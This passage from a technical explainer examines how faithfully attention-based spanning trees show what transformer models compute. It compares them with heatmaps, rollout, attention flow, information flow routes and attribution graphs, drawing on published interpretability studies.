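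They trained models to make the same predictions as the originals with attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights couldn't differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. To see whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, they gave both to a simple network that processes each word separately. The table shows the network's F1 scores on four data sets.

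| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film reviews) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

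The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't prove that the original model relied on those weights. Models trained to have different attention weights classified texts about as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should worry anyone who looks to attention for the one true explanation, but they argue that attention can still provide a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to people but isn't necessarily faithful. By this standard, a high UAS is evidence that a tree is plausible. Ravishankar and colleagues doubted even the trees' plausibility, because the best trees in earlier studies were only slightly better than the baselines.

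Later work suggests that faithfulness depends on the model. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) modified recurrent networks so that removing only a few of the most attended vectors changes the decision. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to rank input words by importance should use saliency methods, which were designed for that. This objection applies less to trees, which are meant to show links between tokens rather than each token's importance. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, says the debate is unlikely to end soon.

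The 2019 results don't carry over directly to transformers. A recurrent network passes information between words before its attention layer, so it often doesn't need particular attention weights. In a transformer, tokens can exchange information only through attention, so the model needs it. But a large model has hundreds of heads, and if one link stops carrying some information, that information may still reach the output through another.

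### What a weight leaves out

A head's output depends on the vectors it combines as well as on the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ A(i, j) f(xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the vector of token j and f applies the head's value matrix and the output matrix that follows it. They measure the contribution of token j by the length of its term, A(i, j) · ‖f(xⱼ)‖.

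In BERT-base, the length of f(xⱼ) typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the head's average. This variation is enough for a token with a smaller weight to contribute more than one with a larger weight. For example, a token with weight 0.40 and relative length 0.78 contributes 0.31, while one with weight 0.30 and relative length 1.22 contributes 0.37. For the separator, large weights tended to go with short vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. This supports Clark and colleagues' idea that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so their weights are a better guide to their contributions.

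Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, so if the attended token is the parent, a tree built from contributions would use rare words as parents more often than a tree built from weights. If the attending token is the parent, the correction matters much less, because it multiplies all the candidate links from a token to its possible parents by the same number, the length of that token's own vector. The tree with the largest product stays the same, and the tree with the largest sum can change only if the algorithm has to break a cycle.

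Kobayashi and colleagues also used contributions to match German words with their English translations in a translation model. The error rate in the best layer was 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for weights alone. Contributions therefore agreed better with human annotation than weights did, but this doesn't test whether the model's output depends on the contributions.

A vector's length is also an incomplete measure of its effect. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and later layers may not use what a head adds. Different weights can also produce the same output. In BERT-base, each value vector has 64 components, so in a text of more than 65 tokens there are always ways to change a row of weights slightly without changing the head's output. Kobayashi and colleagues discuss Brunner and colleagues' proposal to remove the part of the weights that has no effect, leaving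 what they call effective attention.

### Links between positions

As Mareček and Rosa warned, vectors in deeper layers already mix information from several tokens, so a link there joins two positions and not necessarily two words.

The invented matrix for "the dog barked" shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a two-layer model uses it in both layers and gives equal weight to a position's own vector and the attention output. After the first layer, the position of "dog" holds 55% "dog", 30% "barked" and 15% "the". In the second layer, "the" gives this position a weight of 0.70. Of that weight, only 0.385 goes to information from "dog", while 0.21 goes to information from "barked". The tree would show a single link from "the" to "dog".

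Jain and Wallace's experiments suggest that this mixing matters. They also tested models that process each word separately before the attention layer. In these models, the correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.48 to 0.84, higher than in the recurrent models on every data set. They suspect the correlation is lower in the recurrent models because each word's vector may already contain information from all the other words.

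The tree is still an accurate record of which positions attend to which. Mixing can also be useful to a model. Mareček and Rosa suggest that translation encoders gather a phrase's meaning at the position of one word, usually one that already carries much of that meaning. If so, a link to "dog" in a deep layer may really be a link to "the big brown dog". Testing this would require knowing what the position contains, which that layer's attention matrix doesn't show.

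### Steps that span layers

Some computations need heads in different layers. An induction head, for example, continues repeated text. After "Ada Lovelace met Babbage, and Ada", it makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. It depends on a head in an earlier layer:

1. In the earlier layer, each position attends to the one before it. The position of "Lovelace" thereby receives the information that the previous word was "Ada".
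2. In the later layer, the second "Ada" has a query that fits the keys of positions preceded by "Ada". It attends to "Lovelace" and copies information about that word into its own vector.

If the attended token is the parent, the later head's tree places the second "Ada" under "Lovelace". This link shows what the head copies, but not how it found that token. The earlier head's tree is a chain of neighbouring words, which someone comparing it with grammar would dismiss as mere word order. Neither tree shows that the later head depends on the earlier one.

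The notes *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, which draw on work by Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and coauthors, distinguish two ways in which heads work together. An earlier head can change a later head's queries or keys, and so change where that head attends, as in the example. It can also supply content that the later head passes on. Multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers tracks only the content. In the example, this would treat the first "Ada" as a source of information for the prediction, when its main role was to direct the later head's attention.

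### One parent for every token

A tree gives every token except the root exactly one parent, but a computation may need two sources or none. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to add two-digit numbers using as few attention links as possible. The model's first layer attends to the digits being added, and the next attends to the carried digit when there is one.

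For 42 + 35, the position that computes the tens digit needs both the 4 and the 3. If each token's parent is a token it attends to, the tree can keep only one of those links. If the parent is the attending token, the tree can keep both, but it loses links when several positions use the same digit. In the first case, if the position gives each digit a weight of 0.45 and itself 0.10, the link to each digit has a probability of 50%, so the probabilities give no reason to choose either digit as the only parent.

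The opposite problem arises when a token needs no information from the other tokens and the algorithm attaches it anyway, as with the invented object head for BERT. Printing the weights next to the links would expose these weak links, but it would not show where a large weight falls on a short value vector.

### Models trained to use few links

Draye and colleagues also retrained existing language models to use fewer links. They put a gate on every attention weight, which either lets the value through or blocks it completely:

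yᵢ = Σⱼ g(i, j) A(i, j) vⱼ, where g(i, j) is 0 or 1

The model uses the query and the key to compute the probability that a gate is open. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to a target. As with gated attention, a head can switch off, so it doesn't need an attention sink.

The retrained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, used 0.22% of its attention links on average, and the retrained OLMo-7B used 0.44%. The target loss for GPT-2 was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. For OLMo-7B it was 2.29, compared with 2.25. Both retrained models ended within 0.01 of their targets.

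These figures show how badly a tree can fit a head. The GPT-2 model processed texts of 64 tokens, so the causal mask allows each head 2,080 weights. If the percentage refers to these weights, the average head used about five links per text, while a tree would draw 63. The head would then pass nothing along more than 90% of the tree's links. In OLMo, with texts of 512 tokens, the average head used about 580 links, slightly more than the 511 in a tree, but some tokens probably have several sources while others have none.

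The team then looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for a given behaviour. They ranked the heads by how much each affected the model's preference for the right answer, kept the highest-ranked heads and froze the rest. For copying a string of letters, the retrained GPT-2 needed nine heads to account for 90% of this preference, and the original needed 61. A tree from a single head would therefore cover very little of what the original model does, even for this simple task. Across several tasks in both models, the retrained versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links.

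Draye and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the computation in attention is redundant. The results show that a model can perform almost as well with very few links, but not which links the original model relied on, because retraining may have moved the computation to different heads. The same problem limits what parser training can show about the original multilingual BERT.

### Why a head attends where it does

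Even when a link matters, the tree doesn't show why the head formed it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2025) presents a method for explaining attention patterns through features, which are directions in a model's vectors that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

The formula for attention scores makes such an explanation possible. If the vector at each position is a sum of features, the score before the softmax is also a sum, with one term for each pair of features:

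s(i, j) = (1/√d) Σₐ Σ_b zₐ(i) z_b(j) (W_Q uₐ)·(W_K u_b)

Here zₐ(i) is the strength of feature a at position i, uₐ is its direction, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. A large term identifies a feature of the attending token and a feature of the attended token that together raise the score.

Draye and colleagues gave their retrained GPT-2 the text "The opposite of 'large' is", which it should complete with "small". Five links from the last position to "large" carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the prediction. In the original GPT-2, it took more than 40 heads to account for the same share. The keys at "large" depended on features for both "large" and "opposite". The team reports that its findings agree with those of Kamath and colleagues. A tree could show that the last position attends to "large", but it would miss how "opposite" contributes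 to that link.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also replaces links between tokens with relations between features. It describes a head's computation as weighted rules, in which a feature at one position and a feature at another make some output more or less likely. But a single head may not be the right unit for such rules. *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary Anthropic report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, investigates whether models store attention features in superposition, in which case the features would not correspond neatly to individual heads.

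A head that produces good trees for the 1,000 PUD sentences may have another function on other text. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, presents a tool called HeadVis partly because a head's behaviour on a broad range of text can look quite different from its behaviour on a specific data set.

Feature attributions are closer to an explanation than a tree is, but they aren't necessarily faithful to what the model computes. Draye and colleagues, for example, calculated influence with the network's nonlinear steps held fixed, and their features came from an approximation of the model. Intervening in the model itself still gives more direct evidence.

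### Blocking the tree's links

The most direct test of an attention tree is to weaken its links and see whether the output changes more than when other links lose the same amount of weight. The equal amounts matter because the tree contains the heaviest links, and removing more weight usually changes the output more, regardless of which links lose it.

Deleting the whole tree may leave too little weight elsewhere for a fair comparison. In the main example from the explanation of the algorithm, "the cat chased mice", the tree has a total weight of 1.60 and the other links have 1.10. It is therefore better to match the amounts row by row:

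| Attending token | Weight on its tree link | Weight on its other links | Amount to remove in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| mice | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In one run, the analyst removes these amounts from the tree links, which leaves "The" with 0.50 on "cat" and "cat" with no link to "chased". In another run, the analyst removes the same amounts from the other links. In both runs, the analyst rescales each row to add up to 1, as Serrano and Smith did, so that the head's output doesn't shrink in a way that didn't occur in training. Each row has lost the same amount in both runs, so the rescaling is also the same. The analyst then compares how far each run moves the model's output probabilities from the original ones, and repeats this over many texts.

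If weakening the tree links has a larger effect than weakening the comparison links, the tree links carry more information per unit of weight, but the tree structure may not be the reason. Tree links often join neighbouring words, so the comparison links should cover similar distances, and their value vectors should be similar in length. It would also help to compare the tree with the same number of heaviest links chosen without requiring a tree. If the two sets have the same effect, requiring a tree adds nothing to the explanation.

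A small effect in both runs would be hard to interpret, because other heads may compensate. Voita and colleagues removed most of the encoder heads from a translation model with little loss in quality after training it to work without them. The test should therefore also weaken the links in several heads at once.

Two published experiments come close to this test. In a causal model, the attended-as-parent tree consists of each token's heaviest link to an earlier token, so blocking the tree resembles Serrano and Smith's experiment, but applied to every token instead of a single list of weights. Timkey and Linzen intervened in a transformer by redirecting the attention of GPT-2's subject heads, but they chose the links by grammatical role instead of building a tree.

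The reverse test keeps the tree's links and blocks all others to see whether the tree is enough for the model to work. Draye and colleagues report that keeping only the k largest weights for each token breaks a trained model's performance. In a causal model, setting k = 1 is almost the same as keeping only the tree, so the links outside the tree are probably essential as a group.

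## Comparison with other ways of displaying attention

Most people who inspect attention look at a picture of the weights rather than intervening in the model. A maximum spanning tree is one such picture.

### One matrix, four displays

A heatmap shows the whole attention matrix and shades each cell by its weight. For "the cat chased mice", the matrix from the explanation of the algorithm, it looks like this:

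| Attending token | the | cat | chased | mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | ░ 0.10 | █ 0.70 | ░ 0.10 | ░ 0.10 |
| cat | ▓ 0.50 | ░ 0.10 | ▒ 0.30 | ░ 0.10 |
| chased | ░ 0.05 | ▓ 0.40 | ▒ 0.20 | ▒ 0.35 |
| mice | ░ 0.05 | ▒ 0.25 | █ 0.60 | ░ 0.10 |

The other three displays each keep some of the 12 links between different tokens:

| Link | Weight | Above 0.25 | Each token's strongest link | Tree with "chased" as root |
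|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" to "cat" | 0.70 | yes | yes | yes |
| "mice" to "chased" | 0.60 | yes | yes | yes |
| "cat" to "the" | 0.50 | yes | yes | – |
| "chased" to "cat" | 0.40 | yes | yes | – |
| "chased" to "mice" | 0.35 | yes | – | – |
| "cat" to "chased" | 0.30 | yes | – | yes |
| "mice" to "cat" | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| Five other links | 0.05 to 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Share of the total weight | 3.50 | 81% | 63% | 46% |

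The heatmap shows every weight, but the reader has to find the pattern. The threshold of 0.25 keeps both targets of "chased" and both directions between "the" and "cat". The threshold is arbitrary, though, and the link from "mice" to "cat" falls just below it. At 0.45, the graph splits into two separate pairs, and at 0.65, "chased" and "mice" have no links.

Keeping only each token's strongest link always produces a cycle, because following the links eventually leads back to a token already visited. Here the cycle joins "the" and "cat". A longer sentence can split into several groups, each with its own cycle.

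The tree has three links, the same number that a threshold of 0.45 keeps. It drops the link from "cat" to "the" (0.50) and uses the one from "cat" to "chased" (0.30) to join the two pairs. Someone who sees only the tree would think that "cat" attends mainly to the verb. Marking every link that isn't its token's strongest would prevent this mistake. In a causal model with the attended token as the parent, the tree never replaces a token's strongest link with a weaker one.

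### Pictures of single heads

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, an open-source tool that shows attention as lines between tokens and has three views. The head view lists the tokens in two columns and draws a line from each attending token to the tokens it attends to, with heavier lines for larger weights. The model view shows a thumbnail of every head in a grid, with one row per layer. The neuron view shows how much each component of a query and a key adds to their dot product.

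The neuron view can show differences between heads that a tree does not. In one GPT-2 head that Vig examined, attention fades gradually with distance. The queries are nearly the same at every position after the first, so the pattern hardly depends on the words. If the attended token is the parent and the first token is left out, this head's tree would be a chain of neighbouring tokens. A head that attends only to the previous token, and to nothing further back, produces the same chain.

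BertViz shows one text at a time. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tool for studying one head across many texts. The user picks a head from a scatter plot of measurements, such as how strongly it continues repeated text, and then browses the passages where the head attends most sharply. For any link, the tool can list the pairs of features that raise the attention score and the features the head passes on.

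One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 has three unrelated functions. It links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", links the pieces of a long word, and links each line break to an earlier one. A tree from a single text would show only the functions that the text triggers. Browsing examples was also not enough to describe the head fully. The team had to vary the year in a fixed prompt to find that the head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

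Another head links places that don't belong together. The team wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and a country, with one city from outside that country. In 98% of them, the head's attention weight from the country's name to the foreign city was higher than to any of the country's own cities.

In ordinary text, the same head can look random. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head placed 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on an unrelated "a". An earlier head had added information about Zambia at that position, and replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. An attended-as-parent tree would put "Ivory" under "a" without showing why.

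So far, Luger and colleagues have examined links one at a time. This approach would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B", which depends on competition between tokens. They also think that heads that attend over long distances are understudied.

*AttentionViz* (2023) describes a related tool that plots queries and keys together and shows the plots for all 144 heads of a model at once. This makes it easier to spot patterns across heads and layers, but the user has to zoom in to see how one sentence's tokens relate.

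### From tokens to sentences

Token-level displays become unreadable for long texts. *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models* (Seo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Wikipedia article with 2,233 tokens in 50 sentences. A token heatmap of the article has almost 5 million cells, while a sentence heatmap has 2,500.

Their tool, SAVIS, scores a pair of sentences by the largest weight from any token in the first to any token in the second, over all layers and heads:

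ISA(S, T) = max A(i, j), over all layers, all heads, i ∈ S and j ∈ T

The maximum preserves a strong link in a single head, which an average would dilute. But one strong link is enough for a high score, and longer sentences are more likely to contain one. For two 20-token sentences in a model with 144 heads, the score is the largest of 57,600 weights. If the model has an attention sink, the sentence that contains it will score highly with every later sentence unless the analyst removes the sink.

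Seo and colleagues also tested whether the display helps people. Twenty participants looked for errors in a language model's ratings of 100 public comments on a US environmental law and 230 Amazon reviews, and revised the model's prompt to correct the errors. They had 60 minutes for each set. The ratings were initially 77.5% accurate for the comments and 82.5% for the reviews. The table lists the figure for the comments first.

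| Tool | Errors found | Minutes to find an error | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVIS | 7.2 / 7.8 | 7.9 / 7.4 | 88.50 / 84.95 |
| BertViz | 5.3 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 86.25 / 83.70 |
| SAVIS and BertViz | 8.8 / 9.0 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 91.75 / 87.72 |
| Dodrio, another interactive tool | 6.9 / 7.4 | 8.8 / 8.3 | 87.75 / 84.46 |
| No visualisation | 1.5 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 83.13 / 83.10 |

Participants found more than three times as many errors with any of the tools as without one. Combining sentence overview and token detail worked best. Differences in final accuracy were smaller, and for the reviews, accuracy was only 0.6 points higher with BertViz than with no visualisation. The developers of SAVIS ran the study themselves and evaluated the tool mainly on one model architecture. The study measured whether people found mistakes and wrote better prompts, which they could do even if the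 links they saw had not caused the mistakes.

In *ViT-Explainer*, Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) had six people try a guided tour of an image model, including its attention to parts of a picture. The results suggest that the tour is easy to learn and use. None of the attention-tree studies discussed in earlier sections tested the trees on users, so they provide no direct evidence that a tree helps people more than a heatmap does.

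### Following attention through the layers

Heatmaps, line diagrams and trees usually show one layer at a time. Attention rollout, the calculation that Mareček and Rosa used on translation encoders, combines the layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) compares rollout with a second method, attention flow. Both methods adjust the attention matrices as Mareček and Rosa did, halving each weight and adding 0.5 on the diagonal.

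Suppose that a two-layer model has the matrix for "the cat chased mice" in both layers. How much of the word "cat" reaches the position of "mice" after the second layer depends on four paths, one through each position after the first layer.

| Position in between | Weight from "mice" to it | Weight from it to "cat" | Rollout: product | Flow: smaller weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.025 | 0.350 | 0.00875 | 0.025 |
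| cat | 0.125 | 0.550 | 0.06875 | 0.125 |
| chased | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.06000 | 0.200 |
| mice | 0.550 | 0.125 | 0.06875 | 0.125 |
| Total | | | 0.20625 | 0.475 |

Rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a link, so it multiplies the weights on each path and adds the products across paths. Flow treats each weight as the capacity of a link, so a path can carry only as much as its smallest weight. With more layers, paths can share links, so finding the total takes a maximum-flow algorithm.

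| Method | the | cat | chased | mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of "mice" in one layer | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Rollout over two layers | 0.066 | 0.206 | 0.365 | 0.363 |
| Flow over two layers | 0.20 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The position of "mice" now contains slightly more of "chased" than of "mice", according to the rollout estimate. The rollout values add up to 1, but the flow values don't, because the flow method calculates each one as if the other input tokens weren't competing for capacity.

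An analyst can also run the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm on the rollout matrix. In this example, with "chased" as the root, the tree has the same three links as before, but they lead to input words instead of positions that already mix information from several words.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. In 2,000 sentences, they replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. Attention weights in the last layer had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with this effect, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Weights in the first layer, where each position still represents one word, reached 0.69. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews, they used gradients as the reference, and no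 method exceeded 0.14 in any layer they report.

In causal models, rollout and flow both favour early tokens because more positions can see them, so Abnar and Zuidema advise first normalising by the number of tokens each position can see. They put flow's running time at O(d²n⁴) for d layers and n tokens, against O(dn²) for rollout. *AtMan* (2023), which introduces a method based on changing attention weights, describes flow as too computationally demanding for large language models. On the question-answering data set SQuAD, it reports a mean average precision of 23.1 for an adapted rollout and 73.7 for its own method.

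Rollout also gives the same result for an image whichever class scores highest, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses terms such as "information flow" only for the movement that rollout estimates, which can differ from what happens to the model's vectors.

### Starting from a prediction

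*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) starts from the vector the model uses to make a prediction and works down through the layers. At each node, it keeps the links that contribute enough to the node's vector, then does the same at the nodes those links come from. The links include feed-forward networks and residual connections as well as attention.

Each vector y is a sum of the vectors z that its incoming links supply. The contribution of a link depends on how close its vector is to the sum:

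proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. A link's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all incoming links. Suppose three links supply (3, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (4, 2). This sum has size 6, and the three vectors are at distances 2, 3 and 7 from it. Their proximities are 4, 3 and 0, so their importances are 57%, 43% and 0%.

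This measure accounts for the length and direction of each vector, which an attention tree ignores. However, it misses the third vector's effect on the sum, so the display could omit a head that mainly weakens something already present.

All the remaining links lead to the prediction, so the graph is connected like a tree. Unlike in a spanning tree, a position can have several sources, and a token that contributes nothing can drop out. A link's importance is its share of the next vector, not its measured effect on the output.

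Ferrando and Voita compared their routes through GPT-2 small with the results of earlier interventions. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the routes consisted largely of heads that the interventions had identified, plus some general-purpose heads. Their method processed 50 examples in 5 seconds, while an automated search by intervention took 8 minutes. In Llama 2 7B, almost all the heads that focus on the previous token were by far the most important attention heads in their layers. Previous-word heads were also important in the translation models discussed earlier.

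The LLM Transparency Tool (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, *LM Transparency Tool*, 2024) draws these routes. Users can adjust the threshold and click on an attention link to see which head is most responsible for it. The tool then shows that head's attention weights beside its actual contributions. Its developers tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) also traces a prediction backwards, but draws a Sankey diagram, in which a band's width represents the amount of flow. It divides the flow at each node according to the lengths of the vectors that meet there, and divides the attention part according to the heads' average weights. Because dense attention makes the diagram hard to read, users can keep only the k largest contributions.

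Their tool also lets users intervene. Mistral 7B was asked to reverse 13843234 and wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. When the team inserted the vector for "8" before the error, the model wrote 432348313, which corrects the swapped digits but adds an extra 3 at the end.

Attribution graphs link features instead of tokens. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* by training a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks. The substitute's units are features that people can often interpret. A link's weight is the source feature's activity multiplied by its linear effect on the target, which can be another feature or the output.

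For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The attribution graph shows three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and pass through features for saying their first letters. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The team suspects that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the method can't show because it holds the attention weights fixed.

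These graphs can also have millions of links, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain.

The substitute is also an approximation. The largest substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases. Ameisen and colleagues add corrections for each graph that make the output match exactly, but the substitute's mechanism could still differ from the original's. They therefore change features in the original model and check whether the effects fit the graph, which they mostly do. Training a substitute takes a lot of compute, but Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weights models, with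 an online viewer.

### Choosing a display

| Display | What a link means | How many links remain | Combines layers? | Reflects effect on the output? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap or line diagram | One attention weight | Up to n² per head | No | No | One run of the model |
| Attention tree | One weight from the heaviest set that connects all tokens | n−1 per head | Not usually | No | One run, plus about n² steps per head |
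| HeadVis | One weight, with the features behind it | All links of a head, in many texts | Users can trace links between heads | Shows what the head passes on | Many runs, plus trained features |
| SAVIS | Largest weight between two sentences | Up to m² for m sentences | Takes the maximum | No | One run, plus a search through all weights |
| Attention rollout | Estimated share of an input token at a position | Up to n² | Yes | No | O(dn²) |
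| Attention flow | Most that could pass from an input token to a position | Up to n² | Yes | No | O(d²n⁴) |
| Information flow routes | Share of the next vector | Depends on the threshold | Yes | Indirectly | One run, plus tracing |
| Attribution graph | Linear effect of one feature on another or on the output | Often tens of thousands | Yes | Yes, within an approximation | Training the substitute, then building each graph |

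A tree works well for a short input and a single head, especially if the reader can check doubtful links against the heatmap. Trees are also convenient for comparing many heads or layers, because all trees over the same n tokens have n−1 links. The overlap of two trees is the share of links they have in common. *StructLens* compares layers this way, using trees built from distances between vectors. A threshold keeps different numbers of links for a head with sharp attention and one with diffuse attention, which makes their overlap harder to interpret.

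The overlap between two heads' trees needs a baseline because random trees also share links. Two random trees with the same root share (n+2)/n² of their links on average, or 5.5% for 20 tokens. In a causal model with the attended token as the parent, this rises to about 19% because early tokens have few possible parents. Attention sinks can raise the overlap to 100% even if the two heads distribute their attention among the other tokens quite differently, so the analyst should also compare the trees with the sink removed.

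A tree is rarely practical for long contexts. The 2,233-token article would produce 2,232 links for each head. A sentence-level display or the routes for a single prediction would be easier to follow. Routes or a threshold also work better when a token draws on several others, because they can keep all of its sources.

Information flow routes and attribution graphs are better starting points than a tree for choosing an intervention to test what caused an output, because they begin with a particular prediction and cover more of the network than one head.
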